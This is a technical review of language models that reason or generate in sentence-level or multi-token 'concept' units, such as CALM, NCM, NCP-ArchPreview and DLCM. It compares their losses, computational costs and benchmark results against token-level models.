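|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 39 tokens | 5.6 | 10.8 | 25.9 | 8.5 | 67% |
| ProsQA (logic) | 357 tokens | 3.8 | 9.5 | 101.0 | 64.0 | 37% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57 tokens | 4.3 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 50% |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 147 tokens | 9.1 | 8.0 | 58.7 | 26.7 | 54% |

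ProsQA shows the smallest saving because its questions are ten times as long as its reasoning. The figures assume that a small classifier decides when the predicted vector holds the answer, and this classifier was right 98% to 99.8% of the time. In their main experiments, Hwang and colleagues instead decoded the first token of each step to decide this, which takes somewhat more computation.

They describe contextual vectors in the Continuous mode as competitive in accuracy with written chain of thought across the four domains. Their base model was GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters. On CommonsenseQA, they also tried versions with 345 and 775 million parameters, and the sentence-level models performed about as well as chain of thought, sometimes better.

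The only mathematics result for a larger model is less favourable. Hwang and colleagues combined a 345-million-parameter latent model with the encoder and decoder from GPT-2 Small. The combination solved 42.23% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 47.69% for a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning. The experiment was designed to join parts of different sizes, which may explain some of the gap.

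The compared models came from the same family and used the same task data, but their training differed. On GSM8K, the chain-of-thought model trained for 20 epochs and the latent model for 200, after separate training for the encoder and decoder. For every method, Hwang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, which inflates all the scores somewhat. The test sets for planning, logic and everyday knowledge contain only 380, 500 and 611 problems. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a small difference between methods on these tests is weak evidence that one is better.

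Hwang and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors. Accuracy fell faster on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, and the Discretized mode withstood the noise better on both. In that mode, a slightly wrong vector usually still decodes to a proper sentence, and re-encoding that sentence removes the error. In the Continuous mode, the error stays and can grow from step to step. However, the Discretized mode loses much of the saving in computation because it has to decode and re-encode every sentence.

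Larger models were also more sensitive to training settings, and this sensitivity often widened the gap to chain of thought. Hwang and colleagues suspect that extensive training on tokens teaches a model patterns that conflict with the coarser sentence space. If so, adapting a modern token-level model would be harder than adapting GPT-2, and training on sentence vectors from the start might work better.

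### The loss or the sentence

SONAR-LLM gives the clearest evidence about the effect of the loss, because it kept the LCM's vectors and decoder and also worked one sentence at a time. Changing the loss was enough to raise its overlap scores on simple stories to the level of a token-level model. The LCM's clumsy text was therefore avoidable, even for a model that works in sentences. Spectrum's warm-up stage and the earlier objections to squared error support this conclusion.

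However, a loss on words also leaves more of the choices to the decoder. The decoder chooses between taking the train and staying at home while it writes token by token, so the transformer no longer has to select a complete sentence. In Spectrum, the token tower makes all such choices. These results are stronger support for using sentence vectors as context for predicting words than for predicting a whole sentence in one step.

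In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) tested the sentence as a unit of context in a model with no frozen parts. Their Thought Gestalt model generates tokens and can attend only to the tokens of the current sentence and to one vector for each of the previous 40 sentences. It computes each vector from the hidden state at the end of that sentence. The only loss is cross-entropy on the tokens, and the gradient flows back through the stored vectors, so the model learns to store information that helps it predict later sentences.

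Borazjanizadeh and McClelland trained the model from scratch on up to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia, with about 85 million parameters outside the token vectors. Its perplexity was 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a GPT-2 model with the same number of parameters and the same training text. Replacing all earlier sentences, which averaged roughly 25 tokens, with vectors therefore did not worsen perplexity overall. Part of the advantage came from information about sentence boundaries, since GPT-2 improved to 23.7 when they marked the boundaries for it.

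Cutting the text every 25 tokens, regardless of sentence boundaries, raised perplexity to 24.7, and cutting it every 75 tokens gave 24.2. In another experiment, with 30 million tokens of training text, stopping the gradient from reaching the stored vectors raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0. This suggests that the LCM and SONAR-LLM perform worse because they use a frozen embedding space. The comparison is loose, because the vectors in that experiment had not been trained as summaries at all, whereas SONAR's had been trained extensively on translation.

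Exact wording was harder to keep, even with vectors trained for the purpose. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland gave Thought Gestalt and GPT-2 a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and had them complete a copy of it. Both models improved with more training text, but GPT-2 assigned the right name a higher probability because it could attend to the name itself. When the question reversed the relation and asked for John's father, Thought Gestalt improved faster than GPT-2, but at 50 million training tokens it still gave the wrong name about three times the probability of the right one.

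Working in whole sentences therefore seems to limit exact detail more than fluency. SONAR-LLM's trouble with hidden codes and the effect of noise on GSM8K both fit this pattern, and in both cases a change to the decoder or a return to text helped. These models are small by current standards. The largest SONAR-LLM has 1.3 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether training the 7-billion-parameter LCM with a loss on words would have closed its gap with Llama.

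## Generating text as vectors or codes for groups of tokens

SONAR often loses exact details when it encodes a whole sentence as one vector. Some researchers therefore encode much shorter units, such as four tokens, which a small network can reconstruct almost without error. The main model still predicts vectors or codes, and a decoder turns them into words. However, shorter units leave the main model with a longer sequence to predict, and four tokens rarely contain a complete idea.

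### Four tokens in one vector

With a vocabulary of 32,768 entries, each token carries 15 bits. A vocabulary with an entry for every run of four tokens would need 2^60 entries, far too many for a softmax. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, used vectors instead. Their system, CALM, cuts text into chunks of K tokens, usually four. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input, turns each chunk into a vector and back. The 12-token pens trace becomes three chunks:

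"3 × 12 =" | "36 . 36 −" | "7 = 29 ."

CALM's encoder takes only the four tokens in a chunk as input. The decoder produces all four at once, so unlike SONAR's decoder, it cannot base each token on the ones before it. Even so, a vector of ten numbers was enough to recover more than 99.9% of tokens. But Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a model to predict such vectors, because a tiny error in the vector could make the decoder produce unrelated text.

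Adding noise during the autoencoder's training made the vectors more robust. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and the program draws the value at random from that distribution. A penalty keeps the encoder from shrinking the spread to zero. The program also hides 15% of the input tokens from the encoder and 15% of the vector's numbers from the decoder. With 128 numbers per vector, the decoder recovered more than 99.9% of tokens despite random shifts of about 0.3 in each number. For comparison, the penalty favours a spread of 1.

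That accuracy applies to vectors encoded from real text. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, also examined vectors that CALM predicts. They trained a simpler readout to imitate CALM's decoder, and it matched the decoder much less well on predicted vectors than on encoded ones. Training the readout more might shrink the gap, and a mismatch doesn't mean that the decoder's text is wrong. But the gap suggests that predicted vectors differ from encoded ones in ways that a reconstruction test would not detect.

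### A loss that rewards the right amount of variety

CALM's transformer computes a hidden state from the text so far. A small network called the generative head combines this state with random numbers to produce the next vector in one pass, whereas the LCM uses 40 denoising steps. Different random numbers give different vectors, so the head can sample from several possible continuations.

The head learns from an energy loss. If x and x′ are two independent samples from the model and y is the true vector, the loss is

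L = 2 · average of ‖x − y‖ − average of ‖x − x′‖

The first term penalizes samples far from the truth, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. In the earlier example, suppose "She took the train" is at 1 on a line, "She stayed at home" is at −1, and both are equally likely.

| Model's samples | Distance term | Variety term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
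| 1 or −1, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The model does best by producing each real sentence half the time. The blend at 0 has no advantage, and the excessive variety in the last row costs more than it earns. The loss also teaches unequal odds. If she takes the train with probability p and the model produces that sentence with probability q, the average loss is

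4(q − p)² + 4p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p.

This depends on using plain distances. With squared distances, the variety term cancels the spread of the samples, leaving twice the squared error of their mean. The loss then rewards predicting the right average, as in Base-LCM. When Shao and colleagues tried squared distances, CALM's quality score fell to zero. In practice, they estimate the loss from 8 model samples and 100 draws from the encoder's range for the true chunk.

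The energy-based head reached a higher score than the two methods tried in its place, diffusion and flow matching (a related method that needs fewer steps).

### Scoring and sampling without probabilities

CALM can produce samples but cannot say how probable they are, so perplexity is unavailable. The energy loss is no substitute, because its size depends on the autoencoder. Shao and colleagues instead adapted the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting:

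Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ_x P(x)²

P(y) is the probability of the true outcome, and the sum is the chance that two independent samples are identical. The score can therefore be estimated from two samples, by adding 1 for each sample that matches the true text and subtracting 1 if the samples match each other. In the example with two equally likely sentences, a model that picks at random averages 0.5. A model that always picks the sentence about the train scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.

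BrierLM applies this score to runs of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean and multiplies it by 100. It also works for token-level models, since they can produce samples too. Across the training of several such models, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with the cross-entropy loss. It therefore ranks token-level models much as perplexity does, but this agreement cannot be checked for CALM itself.

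Sampling at a low temperature needs a similar workaround. A temperature T below 1 favours likely outcomes by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. A token-level model does this by dividing its scores by T before the softmax. For T = 1/2, CALM can draw two chunks and keep one only if they are identical, which happens with probability P(x)² for each chunk x. If two chunks have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this raises the first to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

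With many possible chunks, identical draws are rare, so Shao and colleagues draw a large batch and count the matching pairs in it. If one chunk appears three times, another appears twice, and no others repeat, the first forms three pairs and the second forms one, so the method picks the first with probability 3/4. The method is approximate, but it approaches the exact distribution as the batch grows. CALM needed batches of about 100 samples to match a token-level model at a temperature of 0.6, and about 200 to match one at 0.5.

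### Quality for a given amount of computation

Shao and colleagues trained CALM and token-level transformers on the Pile, a large public text collection, and tested them on Wikipedia articles. The computation figures include the autoencoder.

| Model | Parameters | Training (10^20 operations) | Generation (10^8 operations per token) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
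| Token-level M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Token-level L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM-M uses 44% less computation than the smallest token-level model in training and 34% less in generation, but it scores slightly lower. Interpolating between the token-level models gives a rough comparison at equal computation. A token-level model that used as much computation as CALM-XL in generation would score about 7.6, well below CALM-XL's 8.53. One that used as much in training would score about 8.5, so at this size CALM saves computation in generation but not in training. CALM-XL also needs more memory, because it has twice as many parameters as the token-level model closest to it in quality.

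The generation figures are too low to include the computation for batches of 100 samples. The head holds about a tenth of the model's parameters, so running it 100 times per chunk takes about as much computation as ten passes through the whole model. For CALM-XL, this adds about 90 × 10^8 operations per token, six times the total for the largest token-level model. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay may be small, but the saving in computation disappears at low temperatures. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their exact sampling method can add significant overhead and suggest looking for methods that need less computation.

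Shao and colleagues also varied K in CALM-L. At K = 1, where nothing is compressed, CALM performed worse than a token-level model and used more computation, so predicting vectors itself lowers quality and adds computation. Raising K from 1 to 2 nearly halved the computation and reduced quality only slightly, and at K = 4 CALM did better than token-level models that used the same amount of computation. Quality dropped more sharply at K = 8. They suspect that larger models could handle larger chunks, but they haven't tested this. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between computation and capability for a model that keeps a full token stream alongside its concepts.

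CALM also depends on returning to text after every step. In a smaller test, BrierLM was 4.70 when the transformer received the tokens decoded from each vector, but only 3.25 when it received the vector itself. Shao and colleagues conclude that such compact vectors are hard for the transformer to unpack. Decoding also makes CALM easier to follow than the LCM, because the reader sees the same words that the model continues from.

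### Coarse codes first, details later

CALM still generates text from left to right. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026) describes NCM, a Stanford system that generates a rough version of the whole text and then refines it. Each stage, or level, consists of codes from a learned codebook.

An encoder first gives each token a vector. The program then quantizes the whole series in levels, each correcting the error left by the previous ones, as the LCM's quantized versions do with a single sentence vector. Unlike the LCM, it shrinks the series at the early levels to a few vectors, each covering a long stretch of text. It then stretches the chosen codebook entries back to full length before subtracting them from what remains. A decoder turns the sum of all the levels into tokens. During training, the program often drops the finer levels and has the decoder reconstruct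 the text from the coarse ones, which pushes useful information into the early codes.

The last level has one code for every token, so NCM doesn't make the text shorter. One schedule that Kumbong and colleagues tested rises evenly from 1 code to 128 over 12 levels, so it uses 774 codes for 128 tokens. NCM saves time because a transformer predicts all the codes at each level in parallel, so the text takes 12 passes instead of 128.

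Parallel prediction can produce codes that don't fit together, because the program samples each code at a level independently of the others. If one code determines "took" or "stayed" and another determines "the train" or "at home", independent sampling gives a mismatch half the time. The hierarchy avoids this if an earlier code has already determined whether she leaves the house. Using more levels improved the text, though with diminishing returns. Kumbong and colleagues also replaced some of the input codes with random ones during training, so that the model would learn to recover from its own errors. The published samples still contain doubled words like "such such" and "the the".

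### Faster than diffusion models

NCM's main reported speed-ups are all measured against diffusion language models, which start from masked or random tokens and revise the whole text over many passes. In matched timing tests on one data-centre processor, NCM was 21 times faster than the strongest diffusion model on LM1B, a set of news sentences, and 10 times faster on OpenWebText, a set of web pages. On XSum summaries it was 31 times faster, because it needed 8 passes instead of 128 and the early passes handled only a few codes.

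The table compares the quality of NCM with that of a leading diffusion model and a token-level model. Most models had roughly 100 million parameters, or 25 to 30 million for Sudoku. Generative perplexity is GPT-2's perplexity on the text each model generates. Lower is better for this measure, and higher is better for the others.

| Test | NCM | Diffusion model | Token-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
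| TinyStories, generative perplexity | 15.41 | 15.43 | 8.89 |
| LM1B, generative perplexity | 93.05 | 97.30 | – |
| OpenWebText, generative perplexity | 83.12 | 77.69 | 35.45 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 28.0 | 26.6 | 24.4 |
| German to English, BLEU | 22.6 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Hard Sudoku, boards solved | 86.1% | 81.3% | 1.0% |

Repetitive text also has a low generative perplexity. A token-level model that always chose the most likely token scored 1.07 on OpenWebText, where real text scores 14.15. Kumbong and colleagues therefore also measured the variety of words, which was close to that of real text for NCM. Two other diffusion models reached perplexities of 62 and 67 on OpenWebText, but their text was less varied.

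NCM thus roughly matches diffusion models in quality and is much faster. It also needed only a fifth to a quarter as much training text as the main diffusion models on LM1B and OpenWebText, counting repeated passes.

### Mixed results against token-level models

On open-ended text, the token-level model was clearly better, with less than half of NCM's perplexity on OpenWebText. It was also better at translation, where NCM matched its BLEU score of 25.2 only by generating 12 translations and keeping the one most similar to the rest, which took 132 passes. NCM beat the token-level model on XSum, but so did two of the older diffusion models, so the token-level baseline may have been weak there. The number of passes isn't a fair way to compare NCM's speed with that of token-level models, because token-level models can store earlier results and process only one new token per pass.

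NCM's lead over the token-level model was largest on Sudoku. With 40, 35 and 30 of the 81 cells filled in, NCM solved 99.5%, 96.5% and 86.1% of boards, while the token-level model solved 14.6%, 5.1% and 1.0%. The token-level model had to write the solution in a fixed order, so it chose a digit for the first empty cell before working out the other cells that constrain it. NCM works on the whole board at every level and can correct a wrong digit later. Kumbong and colleagues see this as support for their idea that coarse-to-fine generation helps with global planning.

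The result shows a weakness of writing an answer in a fixed order. But the token-level model had no reasoning trace in which to work out the cells first, so the comparison doesn't show that NCM would beat a token-level model that reasons in writing. NCM was also trained separately for each task, with its own codebooks, and the largest version had 725 million parameters.

### Whether the units are concepts

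CALM's vectors do not keep the same meaning across different contexts and wordings, as a concept should. The encoder receives only four tokens at a time, so "The bank was closed" has the same range of vectors in a story about a river as in one about money. The boundaries between chunks are also arbitrary. Adding "So" to the start of the pens trace leaves the reasoning unchanged but replaces every original chunk, giving "So 3 × 12", "= 36 . 36" and "− 7 = 29", with the full stop left over. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they focused more on reconstruction than on meaning, and they propose a future autoencoder in which nearby vectors have similar meanings.

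NCM's early codes fit the name "concept" better, since each covers a longer stretch of text. Kumbong and colleagues use the word for the information in these coarse levels. They decoded every level of one translation, about the concern that smaller companies remain vulnerable to hacking and surveillance. The first level gave "However, it is a important to the the and the." The word "hacking" first appeared at level 8 of 11, disappeared at level 9 and returned at level 11. The opening words and grammar became readable well before the main point. This doesn't prove that the early codes lacked the main point, because the decoder has to put a word in every position even when the codes don't yet specify one.

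In other tests, Kumbong and colleagues kept the first three levels of codes for a story about a cold girl who finds wraps that start to move, and regenerated the rest. The moving object became a scarf in one new version and a sweater in another. A story about a boy frightened by a jet became one about thunder or lightning. The early codes therefore preserved the general theme, but also much of the sentence structure and stock phrases such as "something unexpected happened."

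Mixing the early codes of two stories gave less consistent results. One mixture blended a story about drawing with the one about the cold girl. Another began with the boy and the jet, then switched partway through to a puppy on a rainy day, as if the codes described particular stretches of text. Replacing two early codes with random ones changed characters and objects, including some outside the stretches those codes covered. The most direct test of whether a code has a stable meaning would be to put it into many different stories and check that it always has the same effect, but none of these probes did this. They also covered only a few examples, all simple stories.

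### Exact wording or meaning

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cola2*, explain the trade-off between reconstruction and abstraction by splitting up the uncertainty about the text that comes next:

H(text | context) = I(text; vectors | context) + H(text | context, vectors)

The left side is the total uncertainty given the context. The first term on the right is the part that the vectors resolve, and the second is the part left to the decoder. In CALM the second term is almost zero, so the main model has to predict every detail, including whether to write "took the train" or "caught the train". A more abstract vector could leave that choice to the decoder, but then the decoder would have to be a capable language model, and the vector would no longer determine the exact words.

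Guo and colleagues argue that shortening a sequence doesn't necessarily make it more meaningful, and that training on reconstruction alone doesn't ensure that vectors help predict missing or future text. Their system, Cola2, developed with ByteDance, represents each variable-length span of tokens as one vector. During training, the model has to predict tokens hidden from the encoder. The decoder is also trained with clean vectors, noisy vectors and no vectors, so that it can compensate when a vector is poor. Like CALM, Cola2 re-encodes its generated text before continuing.

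*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which describes Cola2's predecessor, reports evidence that the predecessor's vectors share a global semantic structure. Cola2 averaged 60.10 on eight tests after training on 346 billion tokens. It beat Llama-3-8B on two tests of choosing the right continuation, although Llama had trained on more than 43 times as many tokens. But Cola2's decoder started from Qwen, an existing language model, and the 346 billion tokens don't include Qwen's training. Such a decoder can continue a text without any vectors, so these scores are weak evidence of how much meaning the vectors hold.

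## Adding concept prediction to a token-level model

CALM has to pass the exact wording of every chunk through a vector, which leaves little room for anything more abstract. Other models avoid this problem by keeping the full sequence of tokens and writing one token at a time. Part of the network works on a shorter sequence, with one vector for every few tokens, and its output helps to choose the next tokens. If a vector lacks a digit, the model can still attend to that digit's token.

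The main example is NCP-ArchPreview (NCP stands for next concept prediction), which researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in September 2026. They built it on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model whose training data is public, so they could train on the same text.

### One passage through NCP-ArchPreview

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* splits the 32 layers of OLMo-3-7B into a 16-layer token encoder and a 16-layer token decoder, and puts an 8-layer Concept Module between them.

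For the pens trace, "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29.", the token encoder turns the 12 tokens into 12 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The program then averages every four of them:

c_m = (h_(4m−3) + h_(4m−2) + h_(4m−1) + h_(4m)) / 4

This gives three concepts, for "3 × 12 =", "36 . 36 −" and "7 = 29 ." The chunks have the same arbitrary boundaries as CALM's. But unlike CALM's vectors, these concepts also reflect the text before each chunk.

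The Concept Module reads the concepts so far and predicts the next one using product quantization, which cuts a vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook. NCP-ArchPreview uses 32 segments of 128 numbers, with 128 entries in each codebook. Together, these 4,096 entries allow 128^32 (2^224) combinations. The codebooks work in parallel, so the module can predict all the segments at once. The LCM's codebooks worked in sequence, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones.

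For each segment s, the module computes a softmax over the 128 entries and takes their average, weighted by the probabilities π:

ĉ^s = Σ_n π_n^s e_n^s

Suppose a segment had only two numbers and its codebook had three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If their probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the prediction for that segment would be the weighted average, (0.6, 0.2). The 32 segment averages, placed end to end, form the predicted concept ĉ.

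The program adds this vector to the hidden states that enter the token decoder, with a delay known as a causal shift. Once the model has read "3 × 12 =", it can compute the first concept and predict the second, which represents "36 . 36 −". The program adds the prediction at the positions of "=", "36", the full stop and the next "36", because the decoder predicts the four tokens of the second chunk from those positions. Adding it any earlier would spoil the training. At "3", for instance, the decoder has to predict "×", but a vector computed from "×" would already contain information about that token.

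The decoder then produces the next token with an ordinary softmax over the vocabulary. The model still needs one pass per token, so this design doesn't shorten the sequence it writes. The design is meant to produce a better model from the same training text and nearly the same computation.

### What the codebooks do

NCP-ArchPreview learns from two predictions at once. Its loss for tokens is the usual cross-entropy, and its loss for concepts is a squared distance:

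L_concept = average over m of ‖ĉ_m − c_m‖²

A third, auxiliary term moves the codebook entries towards the segments nearest to them, so that the codebooks follow the encoder's hidden states as they change during training. The program looks up nearest entries only to compute this term. The decoder receives only the weighted average, never a quantized concept.

With squared error, the encoder can reduce the loss by giving everything the same vector, a shortcut that also threatened SONAR's training. The team therefore treats the true concept c_m as a fixed target, so the concept loss can change how the encoder represents the earlier chunks but cannot move the target towards the prediction. The token loss also helps prevent the shortcut, since the decoder needs informative hidden states.

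Free regression could produce any vector of 4,096 numbers, but a weighted average always lies between the entries it combines. In the toy segment, it falls inside the triangle formed by the three entries. Training keeps the entries in regions where real concepts occur, so even a poor prediction stays close to the kind of vector the encoder produces.

Even with codebooks, NCP-ArchPreview can still blend possible continuations, as Base-LCM did. However, the blend only guides token prediction, and the model still uses a softmax over tokens to select "took" (the train) or "stayed" (at home).

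ConceptLM, a smaller predecessor with nearly the same design, provides some evidence that the codebooks matter. Liu, Song and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. They trained a version with about 160 million parameters four times, with and without the concept and codebook losses, and averaged its accuracy over nine tests. It scored 39.6% with neither loss, 39.5% with the concept loss alone, and 40.3% with both. Concept prediction therefore helped only when training also fitted the codebooks to real concepts, although differences this small could partly be chance.

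### Results against OLMo-3-7B

NCP-ArchPreview has 8.9 billion parameters. In its first stage, it was trained on the same 5.73 trillion tokens of text as OLMo-3-7B. It reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of those tokens. At the end of the stage, its loss was 0.091 lower, which corresponds to a perplexity about 9% lower. Both models were then trained on about 100 billion tokens from a different mixture of text in a second stage. The table gives benchmark scores in per cent after each stage.

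| Test | OLMo-3-7B, first stage | NCP-ArchPreview, first stage | OLMo-3-7B, second stage | NCP-ArchPreview, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.27 | 45.26 | 79.68 | 83.02 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 72.25 | 80.85 | 78.35 | 81.45 |
| Average of code tests | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 27.10 | 31.38 | 49.31 | 45.62 |

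After the first stage, NCP-ArchPreview led by 2.45 points on average and by 5.99 points on GSM8K. A second evaluation of the same checkpoint gave 46.78% on GSM8K instead of 45.26%. A difference of about a point on one test therefore means little, but 5.99 points is well beyond that. NCP-ArchPreview did worse than OLMo-3-7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions outside the main comparison, scoring 40.28% to OLMo-3-7B's 48.49%.

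The second stage reduced NCP-ArchPreview's average lead to 0.59 points and left it behind on code. Only about a tenth of the second-stage text was code, and the team suggests that a model can fit the whole mixture better while getting worse at the rarer parts of it. Of the three second-stage versions the team tried, the one with the lowest training loss had the worst benchmark scores. If the versions used different mixtures of text, this could be because an easier mixture gives a lower loss.

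The models in these comparisons were trained on the same text, but NCP-ArchPreview has eight more layers than OLMo-3-7B. It was also trained with Muon, a recent method for updating a network's weights, while the released OLMo-3-7B was probably trained with an older method.

### Where the gain comes from

To separate the causes, the team trained several models on the first 200 billion tokens using the same recipe. The Concept Module's eight layers have as many parameters as eight ordinary layers but need only about as much computation as two, because they run on a sequence a quarter as long. The table gives both in units of one ordinary layer.

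| Model | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 32 |
| Compute-matched token-level model | 34 | 34 |
| Parameter-matched token-level model | 40 | 40 |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 40 | 34 |

NCP-ArchPreview had a substantially lower loss than the compute-matched model. It used 85% of the parameter-matched model's computation and came close to that model's loss, but did not beat it. Eight more ordinary layers would therefore have worked at least as well, so the design's advantage is that its extra parameters need less computation. In a separate series of runs at several compute budgets, the team estimated that the OLMo-3 design needs 1.74 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

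NCP-ArchPreview differs from OLMo-3-7B in three ways, and the team added them one at a time. The Concept Module lowered the loss, extra residual connections lowered it further, and the concept loss lowered it again. The team reports these results as loss curves without numerical values, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size. Runs with smaller models give some indication of the sizes.

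The residual connections do not depend on concepts. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running vector. In NCP-ArchPreview, each layer's result is instead a weighted combination of the states from all earlier layers in the same module, with weights that depend on the current text. Further connections carry states between modules. In a version with about 1 billion parameters, adding all of these connections lowered the loss after 150 billion tokens by 0.0323, from 2.2588 to 2.2265, with only 0.05% more computation. The connections within modules accounted for 0.0273 of the drop, and an ordinary transformer could use those too.

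At 3 billion parameters, the team gave the token-level model the same kind of residual connections as NCP-ArchPreview and compared the two at almost equal computation. NCP-ArchPreview's loss, averaged over the first 150 billion tokens, was 0.0098 lower. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Concept Module from that of the concept loss, and NCP-ArchPreview again had more parameters.

The residual connections thus have about three times the effect of everything to do with concepts. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from models of different sizes, and the second is an average over the whole run, including the early part before the concept model's advantage developed. Even so, the residual connections probably account for more of the improvement than the model's name suggests.

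The 3-billion-parameter runs also tested multi-token prediction, a simpler method in which an added layer learns to predict the token after the next one. This lowered the token-level model's loss by 0.0065 but took 15.55% more computation. Concept prediction lowered the loss more with less added computation. Using both methods lowered the loss by 0.0141, so the model seems to learn partly different things from each.

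ConceptLM provides the best evidence on the effect of the concept loss by itself. In the 160-million-parameter test, adding the concept and codebook losses left perplexity on OpenWebText unchanged at 12.64 and lowered it on Wikipedia text from 34.30 to 33.45. The largest gain in accuracy, from 50.7% to 53.0%, was on WinoGrande, where random guessing scores 50%.

Liu and colleagues also compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, an earlier model that has similar layers for groups of tokens but no codebook and no explicit target for the next concept. They trained GPT-2-based versions, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 billion tokens. A parameter-matched token-level model averaged 43.5% on the nine tests, ContextLM 45.0% and ConceptLM 45.1%. Perplexity on OpenWebText was 14.94, 14.60 and 14.40, respectively. Working on groups of tokens therefore produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy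 and more than half of the reduction in perplexity, and explicit concept prediction produced the rest.

The method has shown even less effect on a model that is already trained. Liu and colleagues added two concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.5% for the original Llama after the same further training and 47.2% for a parameter-matched version with two extra token layers. The new layers may need much more training to work well with the old ones.

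None of the full-size ablations reports benchmark scores, so nobody can say how much of the 5.99 points on GSM8K comes from predicting concepts.

### Letting the model place the boundaries

A chunk of four tokens may end in the middle of a phrase or an equation. In *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead have the model learn where each concept ends. Their model, DLCM, passes the tokens through 10 encoder layers, groups them into concepts of varying length, runs 16 wider layers on the concepts and returns to tokens for the last 6 layers. It has no codebook, and its concept layers learn only from the cross-entropy on the next token, so DLCM computes with concepts without explicitly predicting them.

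To place a boundary, the model compares each token with the one before it. It computes a vector q from the earlier token's hidden state and a vector k from the later one's, and turns their cosine similarity into a probability:

p_t = (1 − cos(q_(t−1), k_t)) / 2

The probability p_t is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. When the model is in use, a new concept begins wherever p_t is at least 0.5. During training, the program samples boundaries from sharpened versions of these probabilities, so training covers different divisions. The model then averages the hidden states within each concept.

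An additional loss keeps the average concept length near a target, usually four tokens. Without it, training would do little to encourage merging, because finer concepts make tokens easier to predict. Even with it, the token-prediction loss can push the number of concepts above the target. In one experiment, a learned boundary predictor first reduced sequences of 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 concepts, but the number rose to about 4,300 as training continued. With a fixed rule that compared neighbouring hidden states, it stayed near 2,000. Qu and colleagues therefore keep the token-prediction loss from acting directly on the decision to place a boundary.

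Applying the length target to a whole batch of texts, instead of to each text separately, lets some texts have longer concepts than others. This raised the average concept length from 3.15 to 3.92 tokens and improved accuracy on five of six tests.

Some of the resulting concepts are natural phrases. With a target of four tokens, one sentence begins "So I | 've been trying | to perfect | my morning coffee routine lately". Others are less natural, such as "complex analysis that establishes", which joins the end of one phrase to the start of the next. Concepts average 3.5 tokens in casual English and 4.4 in mathematics and science, although one might expect mathematics to need shorter ones.

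Qu and colleagues trained DLCM and a token-level model on 1 trillion tokens each. They describe the models as parameter-matched, but DLCM has 2.3 billion parameters and the token-level model has 1.3 billion. The match is in the computation needed to run them, though the two abstracts of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* differ on this. The preprint's abstract describes the computation as matched, while the conference abstract reports about 34% less for DLCM.

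Qu and colleagues report average scores on 12 tests of 43.92% for DLCM and 41.23% for the token-level model, a gain of 2.69 points. The token-level model's individual scores do average 41.23%, but DLCM's average 42.24%, so the correct gain is 1.0 point.

DLCM gained most on OpenBookQA (3.0 points), the easy part of the ARC science questions (2.6) and PIQA (2.4). It did worse on four tests: BoolQ (by 1.5 points), RACE (0.7), MMLU (0.3) and CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU (0.2). The MMLU and CMMLU results are uninformative because both models scored about 25% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. The losses on BoolQ and RACE are more informative. Questions in both tests are about a given passage, and the answer can depend on a single word.

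Qu and colleagues suggest that DLCM blurs such details inside a concept. In a comparison on 100 billion tokens of training text, DLCM predicted the first few tokens of each concept better than a token-level model, but its results between about the fourth and fifteenth tokens were mixed. Its decoder can still use the hidden states of individual tokens, which probably explains why its losses are small.

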